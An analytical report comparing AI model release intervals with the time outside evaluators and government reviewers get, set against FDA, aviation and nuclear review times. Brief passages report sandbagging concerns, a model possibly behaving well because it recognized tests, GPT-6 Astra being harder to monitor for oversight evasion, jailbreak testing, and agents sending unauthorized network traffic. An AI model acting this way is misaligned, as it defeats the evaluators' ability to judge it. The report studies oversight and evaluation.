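Customers who want only Anthropic's best model wait much longer. The two intervals between Fable releases were 84 and 69 days. A government order kept Fable 5 off the market from June 12 to July 1, so customers had it for 65 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it.

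Opus was Anthropic's top line until the Fable line launched in June, so tracking the company's best generally available model, whatever its name, gives a longer series. That series consists of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and the three Fable models, with a mean interval of 55 days. It excludes Opus 5, which Anthropic described as coming close to Fable 5, and Opus 5.5, which it described as matching Fable 5.1 on most work, because neither was a new best. The 55-day figure better shows how often Anthropic offers the public a more capable model, while the 22-day figure suits someone who has to look at every new model.

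### OpenAI's and Google's launches

| Developer | Model | Launch | Days since the developer's last launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | 19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | 27 |
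| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17 | 22 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | 63 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 23 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 41 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 28 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 12 | 2 |
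| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | 6 |

The date for GPT-6.2 comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The last three Google dates come from company announcements by Kavukcuoglu (2026): *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

OpenAI's mean interval over these seven launches is 35 days. The mean is 69 days if we count only its most capable models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), which launched 77, 56 and 75 days apart.

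Tracking one product name through OpenAI's list is not a reliable way to measure the interval between frontier releases, because the name can move to a different tier. Sol was the top model of the GPT-5.6 family in July, but Astra has been the top model since September, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the efficient choice for everyday work. The Sol launches came 75, 7 and 49 days apart, but these intervals don't all measure the time between top models.

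Google's mean interval is 26 days, but its record is the hardest to reduce to one number. For the 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October, Google launched no model larger than Flash, its line built for speed and low cost. It launched four generations of Flash in that time, and called Gemini 3.5 Flash its most intelligent model for sustained work on agentic and coding tasks. Excluding Flash because of its name gives a gap of almost eight months, while including it gives a gap of a few weeks.

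Comparisons between developers need to cover the same period. From July 1 to the last launches in the tables, the mean interval was 22 days for Anthropic, 26 for OpenAI and 20 for Google. Starting OpenAI's count in April and Anthropic's in July would make OpenAI look much slower, mostly because of the 77-day wait for GPT-5.6.

### Counting the updates between launches

Developers also change models and products between launches. OpenAI's API changelog dates the launches of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra 185 days apart. In that period, the changelog has entries on 50 days when OpenAI did not launch a general-purpose text model. On at least six of those days, OpenAI released an updated version of its everyday chat model in the API or fixed a text model already in use. The entries on the other 44 days concern products, prices, settings and other kinds of model.

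These entries make OpenAI's release interval depend heavily on the rule:

| What counts as a release | OpenAI's mean interval |
|---|---|
| A new most capable model (April 23 to November 17) | 69 days |
| Any new general-purpose text model (April 24 to October 26) | 37 days |
| The same, plus changes to text models already in use | 17 days |
| Any dated entry in the API changelog | 3.4 days |

The last figure is one-twentieth of the first. It includes price cuts, which no one proposes to review, so it is poor evidence that outside review is hopeless. But the 69-day figure leaves out model updates, which can change how a system behaves for millions of people.

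Entries in Anthropic's platform notes are similarly frequent. Between September 22 and November 9, the company launched four models and added entries on 20 other days. Google's changelog has 19 such days in the 147 days from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, or about one every eight days. Each company decides what to record, so the difference doesn't show that Google changes its products less often.

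Counting the days with entries in ChatGPT's release notes is safer than counting the entries. The notes for September 29 have 16 entries, only one of them for a new model, and the entry for October 29 appears twice. The notes have entries on 28 of the 61 days in September and October.

Logs can also miss a change that matters to customers. When Google retires a model, it may automatically send requests for the old model to a newer one. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that collects developers' notes, this will happen to Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 63 days after its launch. Software that a company built on Argon will then run on Gemini 4 Carbon unless the company changes it, but the launch record has no new date for that switch.

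### Why the industry's interval is shorter than any developer's

The most striking published figures cover the whole industry. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI between March 14, 2023 and July 16, 2026. The count excludes image, video and embedding models, and treats a family launched on one day as one release. It gives these mean gaps in days:

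| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto's 2026 figure for Anthropic matches the mean interval of exactly 29 days between the six Claude launches from February 5 to June 30, so Segreto presumably counted only intervals between launches within the year. Including the 73-day gap before the first launch of 2026 would raise the mean to 36 days. Such choices matter more over short periods, because one long gap is a large share of the total.

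The average gap between releases across the industry shrinks as the count includes more developers, even if none of them releases models faster. If six developers each release a model every 60 days, on different dates, the industry-wide gap averages 10 days. In general, a developer with a gap of G days releases 1/G models a day, and the industry-wide gap is 1 divided by the sum of all the developers' rates.

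Since July, the three developers in the tables above have each averaged 20 to 26 days between launches, but their 19 launches together came about 7 days apart on average. That is close to Segreto's figure of 8 days for seven developers in the first half of the year. The launches also came in clusters. All three companies launched a model between September 1 and 3, and five launches came in the ten days from November 9 to 18.

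Segreto calls the industry figure "largely a composition effect" and notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral, Z.AI and MiniMax would shrink the gap further. Composition explains why the industry's gap is so much shorter than any one company's, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the gap has fallen since 2024. By the formula above, the combined gap for Anthropic and OpenAI fell from about 55 days in 2024 to 16 days in early 2026, so their combined release rate more than tripled. The industry's gap fell by a similar factor, from 29 days to 8. The two companies produced roughly half of all releases in each year, so the rest of the field sped up or grew at about the same rate.

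The industry-wide gap is useful for estimating the workload of one reviewer responsible for every developer's models. A single developer cannot use it to estimate how many of its own releases would be waiting at once, because dividing a review time by 8 days would overstate that backlog by a factor of about three or four.

Segreto extended the trends and projected that the industry as a whole would release a new model every day by about 2029 or 2030. Anthropic alone would reach daily releases around 2031, and OpenAI around 2033. Segreto doubts these projections because part of the past speed-up came from a one-time change, when developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to ship them in smaller pieces. To halve the interval again, developers would need something new, such as faster training or AI that automates research.

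Google's releases are another reason for doubt. Segreto found that the gap between them had widened in 2026, so on that trend Google would never reach a daily release. Google then launched models on seven dates between July 21 and November 18. Half a year of data is too little to tell a slowdown from a pause between model generations.

### Counting only large steps in capability

Many launches are cheaper or faster versions of models a developer already sells. A reader concerned mainly with new dangers might want to count only the launches that advance the frontier, which are much rarer.

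In data from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the interval between releases depends on which releases are counted. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), Tunguz used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and combines the results in an index. The major developers had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, or one every day and a half. But the median gap between large steps, meaning a new top score at least three points above the old one, was about three and a half months.

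The longer interval is less well supported than the shorter one because the sample began in November 2025 and Tunguz published in August 2026, which leaves room for only two or three gaps of that length. The three-point threshold is also arbitrary. A lower threshold would count the smaller steps between the large ones and give a shorter interval.

Tunguz also found no upward trend in the number of releases per month, which seems to conflict with the halving Segreto reported. Both can be right, because Tunguz counted a much broader range of models over a shorter time, and the share of flagships could have grown while the monthly total stayed flat.

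In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used several versions of the same data to measure whether AI progress had sped up. One included only models that beat all earlier ones. Another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not minor variants. A third filled in a value for every day between record-setting models, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

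To see why that last step matters, suppose a score rises 12 points a year. A developer could make that gain with one release that adds 12 points or twelve that add one point each. Capability improves at the same speed in both cases, but a curve fitted to individual releases gives a year with twelve releases twelve times the weight of a year with one.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures, under every version of the data, and no acceleration on the fourth. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. So progress on those tasks has sped up, rather than only appearing faster because releases are more frequent.

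### What could lengthen the intervals

OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The interval before Astra was still 56 days, shorter than the one before GPT-5.6, so a reader couldn't have detected the delay from the release dates alone.

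On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would affect the interval in different ways:

- **A training delay.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. This pushes back the first model from that training run. It need not affect further releases built on earlier runs.
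- **A pause in general release.** Anthropic won't release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This could lengthen the interval directly, and it has no end date.
- **A 14-day wait.** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for its own research on capabilities. Customers don't have to wait. The next model may arrive a little later because researchers get the newest tool later, but they can keep using the previous one in the meantime.

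A delay to one training run also delays progress by a shorter time, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The mean of 22 days counts only completed intervals, so a pause after Fable 5.2 would not change it until the next model launched. The FDA's early averages for device reviews have the same flaw. A fair report during a pause would give both the mean and the number of days since the last launch.

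Commercial pressure discourages longer intervals. Segreto expects that if a developer slows down, it will lose API revenue to competitors within a quarter, and a pause by one company does not slow the others.

Faster research could also offset a pause. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research, which is the kind of new mechanism Segreto thought another halving would need. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

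Faster progress doesn't have to mean more frequent releases, since a developer can put more improvement into each one. Anthropic's models came 55 days apart in 2025, by Segreto's count, and now come about 22 days apart, or two and a half times as often. By a rough calculation, at twice the earlier speed, 22 days bring as much progress as 44 days did before, so the average release carries a little less improvement than in 2025. Releases in the Fable line, however, average 77 days apart, which is worth about 150 days, or five months, of progress at the earlier speed.

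## How long outside reviewers of AI models have had

A few organizations do most of the outside testing of frontier models. METR and Apollo Research are independent, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

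### The access windows on record

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed evaluation reports published by developers and evaluators and concluded that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, though Apollo and UK AISI had slightly less for Sonnet 4.5.

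| Window | Length | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 week | Actual |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 week or less | Actual |
| Claude Fable 5, safeguard testing by UK AISI | "Brief" | Actual, length not given |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) | Minimum for most evaluations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Maximum, voluntary |

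The European and American figures are almost equal in calendar days, but the European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum. A US developer that gave the government three days with a model would still be within the order's limit.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues read this as the minimum a signatory must provide, though the word "most" leaves a company some room to argue that a particular test needs less. Public holidays add to the calendar time, so a window that opened in mid-December would run well into January.

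Charnock and colleagues also sort outside access into three levels. Even the lowest, which they suggest for minor updates and low-risk models, gives evaluators at least 20 business days. They found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more time than that, but they used only public information, so some undisclosed review periods may have been longer.

### What evaluators do with the time

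An evaluator first needs working access to the model. The public version may refuse a dangerous request, which doesn't show whether the model could have complied, so evaluators usually ask for a "helpful-only" variant, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. They also like to see the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a model that can't do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming.

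Evaluators then test the model. For hacking, they might give it a practice network to break into. For biology, they might ask questions that an expert could answer but a novice couldn't. They often have to build a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, because a good one can greatly improve the model's performance. Finally, they read transcripts to find out why attempts failed, fix what was wrong with the test, run it again and write up the findings.

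Some of this work speeds up with more staff or computers. One hundred attempts at a task can run in parallel almost as fast as one. Steps that depend on an earlier result have to run in order, so they set the minimum calendar time. Suppose an evaluator needs one business day to set up and one to write the report, and each round of testing, reading and fixing takes three. A window of five business days leaves time for one round, and one of 20 days leaves time for six. With more computing power, the evaluator could run more attempts in each round but couldn't fit in another round.

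Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same whatever the length of the window, so more days always mean more expert hours. That is reasonable for comparing windows, but it leaves out sending a bigger team for a shorter time. A bigger team could cover more risks by testing them at once, but it would help much less with a test that needs several rounds.

Repeated attempts matter because a dangerous ability may appear only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5 percent of attempts, an evaluator who tries 10 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no success (0.95^10). With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. Developers can reduce the number of attempts needed by giving evaluators log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next word. Evaluators can use these to estimate how often the model would give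 a particular answer.

Deeper access takes more time to use. Fine-tuning lets evaluators train the model a little further to bring out abilities that prompting misses. Full "white-box" access lets them examine and alter the model's internal calculations. By early 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think such work would need more than 20 business days. An evaluator with only a week may also be unable to use a detailed account of the developer's own tests. OpenAI once gave METR something quicker to review, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

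Developers must also agree on terms, set up secure accounts and assign staff to supervise the evaluation. Some of this can happen before the model is ready, especially if both sides use a standard agreement, but if it starts on the first day of access, it uses up part of the review period.

### What short windows prevent

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks and known tricks for getting around safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. They may therefore underestimate what the model can do, and should have low confidence in their estimate.

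Apollo's work on Sonnet 4.5 raised a question that a week may not settle. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognized the tests. Finding out whether that was the reason takes further experiments, or at least a close reading of many transcripts.

There is little evidence on how much more outside reviewers would find if they had longer. Most of it comes from evaluators' descriptions of what they had no time to do, and evaluators have an interest in asking for more time. A better test would compare what the same team found in the same model after one week and after four, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

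A brief test can also find something important. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Outside testing firms hadn't found one for long tasks either. UK AISI, however, had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". The company and the public would have wanted to know before the launch whether UK AISI could have found one with another week.

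### When the model changes during the window

Developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. A longer review gives better evidence about the version tested, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that this version is too different from the one customers get.

A developer can avoid this by finishing the model before evaluators start and not changing it while they work. This delays the release by the full review window, about four weeks under the EU provision and one week under the arrangement for Sonnet 4. If the developer shares an early version, the review may cause no delay, but someone has to judge whether the later changes matter. OpenAI's rollback of o4-mini after a change to response length shows that a developer can misjudge the effect of a late change.

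Safeguards can change after release even if the model doesn't. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for approved users of Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's filters were stricter than ideal and that it planned to narrow them. UK AISI's finding about those filters applied to the settings it had tested, so each later adjustment made the finding a little less informative about the product in use.

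### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days early. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The signed version also adds a clause stating that it creates no mandate.

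The 30 days may end before the public launch. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes them as running up to the planned release to "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. A model could therefore spend 30 days in government review and then more time with the partners that isn't part of the review.

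Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. The tests behind that decision and the threshold are classified, and the government shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### Three delayed releases in 2026

| Model | Who imposed the delay | Length | Published review result |
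|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, through export controls | 19 days off the market, June 12 to July 1 | None known |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, by request to OpenAI | 13 days of limited access, June 26 to July 9 | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI's own findings |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the order was issued. The company had launched Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and, in collaboration with the government, offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the government's action as a directive to halt foreign use of the two models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls it a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic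 suspended access for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell at once which were foreign.

This was more like a product recall than a pre-release review. Customers had been using Fable 5 for three days and some had begun to build on it, so the interruption probably hurt them more than a later launch would have. Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch, but that did not protect it from a hold afterward.

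The government stepped in earlier with GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on June 24 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" at first, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

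OpenAI opened the limited preview two days later, on June 26. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but did not think such a process should "become the long-term default". The government cleared the broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. The preview took up the last 13 of the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and the public launch. The government's involvement lasted longer than that, because OpenAI had briefed officials on the model before the preview began. Outsiders learned nothing from the clearance about what officials had tested or found.

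People disagree about whether OpenAI had a real choice. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic, two weeks earlier, implicitly threatened every other developer. The order's text rules out a mandatory licensing requirement. Altman's public comments support Conner's view of the practical effect, since he called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, but they don't show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

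Conner, whose organization is a liberal advocacy group critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its separate attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay had to do with the model.

OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra, and it didn't disclose how long the added safety testing took. It published some results when it launched the model on September 3. Axios reported that OpenAI gave the model its first "critical" rating for cybersecurity and limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Although these are a developer's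 findings about its own product, the public learned more from them than from either of the government's holds.

One reason for the government's silence may be that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo reported the instruction, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI had been the government's main testing unit and had shared information about models' capabilities with the public.

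### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It briefed selected companies on August 4 and has not published the text. Much of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the briefing, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a review of up to 30 days, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close to final as possible, which reduces the risk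 of testing a model that later changes.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final text, so they have had to rely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies still didn't know how to start a review, who would examine their models or which models counted. One source described the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". A developer that isn't sure whether the framework covers its next model can't schedule the 30 days.

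The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government replied on October 30. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, although an official had told Axios in August that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would broadcast them.

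The government had to list the records it withheld, and that list contains the best documentary evidence of how the system works. It describes 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that named trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. Officials were therefore approving partners more than a month before the framework existed. The first message came a day before the GPT-5.6 preview. The government drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes, which fits Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval.

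The list doesn't include the models' names or how long officials had them, so it can't show whether any review used the full 30 days or whether the government reviewed Astra before its launch.

Another open question is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, UK AISI could lose the pre-release access it has had to American models, or get it only after the US government has finished.

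## Setting the two sets of times side by side

Outside evaluators have usually had about a week to test an AI model, and the longest window in any published rule is around a month. Regulators in other industries take anywhere from no time to more than eight years, depending on the change under review. Each row of the table covers one type of review, and an asterisk marks rows whose figures were measured in different ways.

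| Review | Target | Achieved time | Change treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, 510(k)* | 90 agency days | 141 or 156 calendar days on average | Prior approval |
| Device, panel-track supplement* | 180 agency days | 320 calendar days on average | Prior approval |
| Device, 180-day supplement | 180 agency days | No published average | Prior approval |
| Device, real-time supplement | 90 agency days | Probably 90 calendar days or less | Prior approval |
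| Device, 30-day notice | None | 30-day wait | Notify and proceed |
| Device, note to file | None | None | Record-only |
| Drug, major manufacturing change | 4 months | No published average; 97% on time | Prior approval |
| Drug, moderate manufacturing change* | 6 months | Wait of 0 or 30 days | Notify and proceed |
| Drug, new use, standard review | 10 months | No published average; 95% on time | Prior approval |
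| Drug, minor change | None | None | Record-only |
| Aircraft, new version of an airliner* | None | 10 to 101 months | Prior approval |
| Aircraft, supplemental certificate* | None | Several months to a year or more | Prior approval |
| Nuclear, routine amendment* | 12 months | Roughly 240 to 300 calendar days | Prior approval |
| Nuclear, emergency amendment | 1 month | 2 and 5 days at one plant | Prior approval |
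| Nuclear, change under 50.59 | None | None | Record-only |
| AI, outside evaluation* | At least 20 business days (EU code) | 1 week or less for two 2025 models | No approval needed |
| AI, US government review | Up to 30 days | Not disclosed | Voluntary |

The marked rows need these cautions:

- **Devices.** The targets leave out the applicant's time and the achieved averages include it. The FDA has a separate goal for panel-track supplements and original PMAs together, an average of 285 calendar days according to MedTech Dive, and that is the fairer one to set against 320.
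- **Moderate drug changes.** The target covers the FDA's decision, while the achieved figure is how long the company waits before shipping.
- **Aircraft.** The airliner figures run from first flight, so they include most of the maker's own testing. The figures for supplemental certificates are company estimates with various starting points.
- **Nuclear amendments.** The target starts after a 30-day acceptance review, which the estimate of achieved time includes.
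- **AI evaluation.** The target is a minimum from a European code, and the achieved times come from arrangements Anthropic made with evaluators itself.

On the AI side, the answer depends on whether every new model counts or only a developer's new best one.

| Developer | Any new model, since July 2026 | New most capable model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 days | 55 days |
| OpenAI | 26 days | 69 days |
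| Google | 20 days | No reliable figure |

The worked examples below use 22 days and 69 days, which are close to the two ends of this range. These figures come from different companies, so a claim about one developer should use both figures from that developer's row.

### Releases per review

Little's law, a basic result about queues, states that the average number of items in progress equals the rate at which items arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends in the process. It takes three steps to see why. If a developer releases 100 models over 2,200 days and each gets a 156-day review, the reviews add up to 15,600 review-days. Spread over 2,200 days, that makes an average of 7.1 reviews open on any given day. And since 100 releases in 2,200 days is one every 22 days, dividing 156 by 22 gives the same answer. In general:

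releases per review = arrival rate × review time = review time ÷ release interval

The law holds whether releases come evenly or in bursts, as long as the period is long enough that reviews starting before it or finishing after it hardly matter. FDA data can be used for a rough test. The agency accepted 3,867 510(k)s from fiscal year 2025, or 10.6 a day, and the average review took 141 days, so about 1,500 should be open at any time. According to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), 1,551 accepted applications were awaiting a decision on June 30, 2026. The estimate is within 4 percent of that count, even though the 141-day average leaves out applications that companies withdrew or abandoned.

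For a device review, the example uses the longer of the two 510(k) averages, the 156 days that the investment bank BTIG calculated, as reported by MedTech Dive (2026). Here it is alongside the EU code's minimum and a nuclear amendment that takes a full year:

| Review time | Releases per review at 22 days | Releases per review at 69 days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days (EU code) | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 156 days (device 510(k)) | 7.1 | 2.3 |
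| 365 days (nuclear amendment) | 16.6 | 5.3 |

The counting rule changes every row by a factor of three, while disputes over the review time matter less. Replacing BTIG's 156 days with the FDA's 141 only lowers the device row to 6.4 releases at the shorter interval and 2.0 at the longer one. The nuclear row is more sensitive to the review time, because amendment reviews usually finish before their target. A review of 240 to 300 days would span 11 to 14 releases at the shorter interval. The NRC's 9-month schedule for a request by the fuel maker Framatome to enrich uranium further would span about 12.

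If a 28-day review had started on each launch day, Anthropic would have had an average of 1.3 reviews open at a time. But it would have had three open from October 7 to 20, after it launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days.

### What seven open reviews would mean

Reviewers could keep up with seven releases per review if seven or eight teams each took one model at a time. If every model had to wait for approval, customers would still get a new one every 22 days, but each would reach them 156 days later than it does now. A backlog would grow only if there were too few teams to finish reviews as fast as models arrived.

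The bigger problem is that the findings would be out of date. By the time a team reported on one model, the developer would have about seven newer ones awaiting review, and any serious flaw the team found might also be in all seven. If reviews took place after release instead, customers would have moved on to newer models before the report came out. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the phrase "formal governance without effective control" for supervision that inspects a system only after something newer has replaced it.

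In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic from AI agents that the company was training and testing. They didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, even though the people involved had full access to the systems. That lag of about two months is nearly as long as the 69 days between releases of OpenAI's top models.

Late findings still have some value because developers often keep a model available after launching its successor. Anthropic, for example, left Opus 4.1 in its apps for 53 days after Opus 4.5 came out. A finding about the old model also gives reviewers something specific to check in the new one.

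One release per review should not be treated as the line between safe and unsafe. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason in principle why an adequate review must be shorter than the development it follows, but they regard the gap between the two as a warning sign. They would rather track "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or releases the next model before anyone has properly assessed the important problems found in the last one. A developer with one open review and an unexplained incident could have much more review debt than a developer with seven open reviews and no unresolved problems.

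### How much of a model's time as the newest version a review uses up

For reviews that are still running at launch, the more useful number is often the share of a model's time as the newest version that passes before the report arrives:

share used = (review time − days of access before launch) ÷ days until the next release

Above 100 percent, the report comes out after the next model does. These are the results for Anthropic's recent launches with a 28-day review:

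| Model | Days until the next Claude launch | Share used, access from launch day | Share used, access one week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 39 | 72% | 54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 21 | 133% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 6 | 467% | 350% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 311% | 233% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 33 | 85% | 64% |

The times are better compared model by model than by their mean. Two of the five reports would have arrived in time even without early access, but dividing 28 days by the 22-day mean gives 127 percent, which could be misread as showing that every report would be late.

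The table also makes reviews look slower by counting Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that didn't replace Opus 5.5. If only a successor in the same line counts, Opus 5 was the newest Opus for 60 days and Fable 5.1 the newest Fable for 69, so a 28-day review would have taken up 47 and 41 percent of those periods. A 156-day review is longer than the interval between releases under either rule. If one had started when Fable 5.1 launched, its report would be due on February 4, 2027, 87 days after Fable 5.2 came out.

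Giving reviewers the full 28 days before launch reduces the share to zero, but it delays the launch unless they can work on a version that is still changing.

### Objections to the review times

Device companies account for much of the time that device reviews take. The average 510(k) from fiscal year 2025 went through 1.7 rounds of review and took 141 days, nearly half of them with the applicant. For PMAs and panel-track supplements from fiscal year 2024, companies accounted for 149 of the 320 days. Counting only the FDA's 76 days lowers the number of releases per 510(k) review from 6.4 to 3.4 at a 22-day release interval, and from 2.0 to 1.1 at a 69-day interval.

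Calendar days are the right measure of how long a company waits. Agency days are better for working out how many review teams are needed, since a team can work on another application while it waits for answers. AI developers waiting to launch would probably reply faster than device companies, so a reasonable guess for an AI review that required as much work as a 510(k) is between 76 and 141 days.

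The ratio of review time to release interval covers only the wait after a product is ready. It leaves out the years drug companies spend on trials before they file, which is another objection to the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the main burden of an approval system lies in those trials, not in the agency's decision. That is a good reason not to use review time to measure the burden of regulation, but the trials don't lengthen the wait that the ratio measures.

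FDA reviewers have seen the results of the earlier trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, while most AI evaluators produce their evidence during the review. Twenty-eight days with a new model therefore allow less scrutiny than 28 days with a finished drug application.

AI tests also run on computers, so they finish faster than clinical trials. Suppose evaluators spend 8 days of a 28-day review waiting for tests to run. Running the tests ten times as fast would save about 7 days and cut the review to about 21 days, just under one 22-day interval. But fitting a 156-day review into the same interval would require every part of it to go about seven times as fast, including the questions and answers between reviewer and developer.

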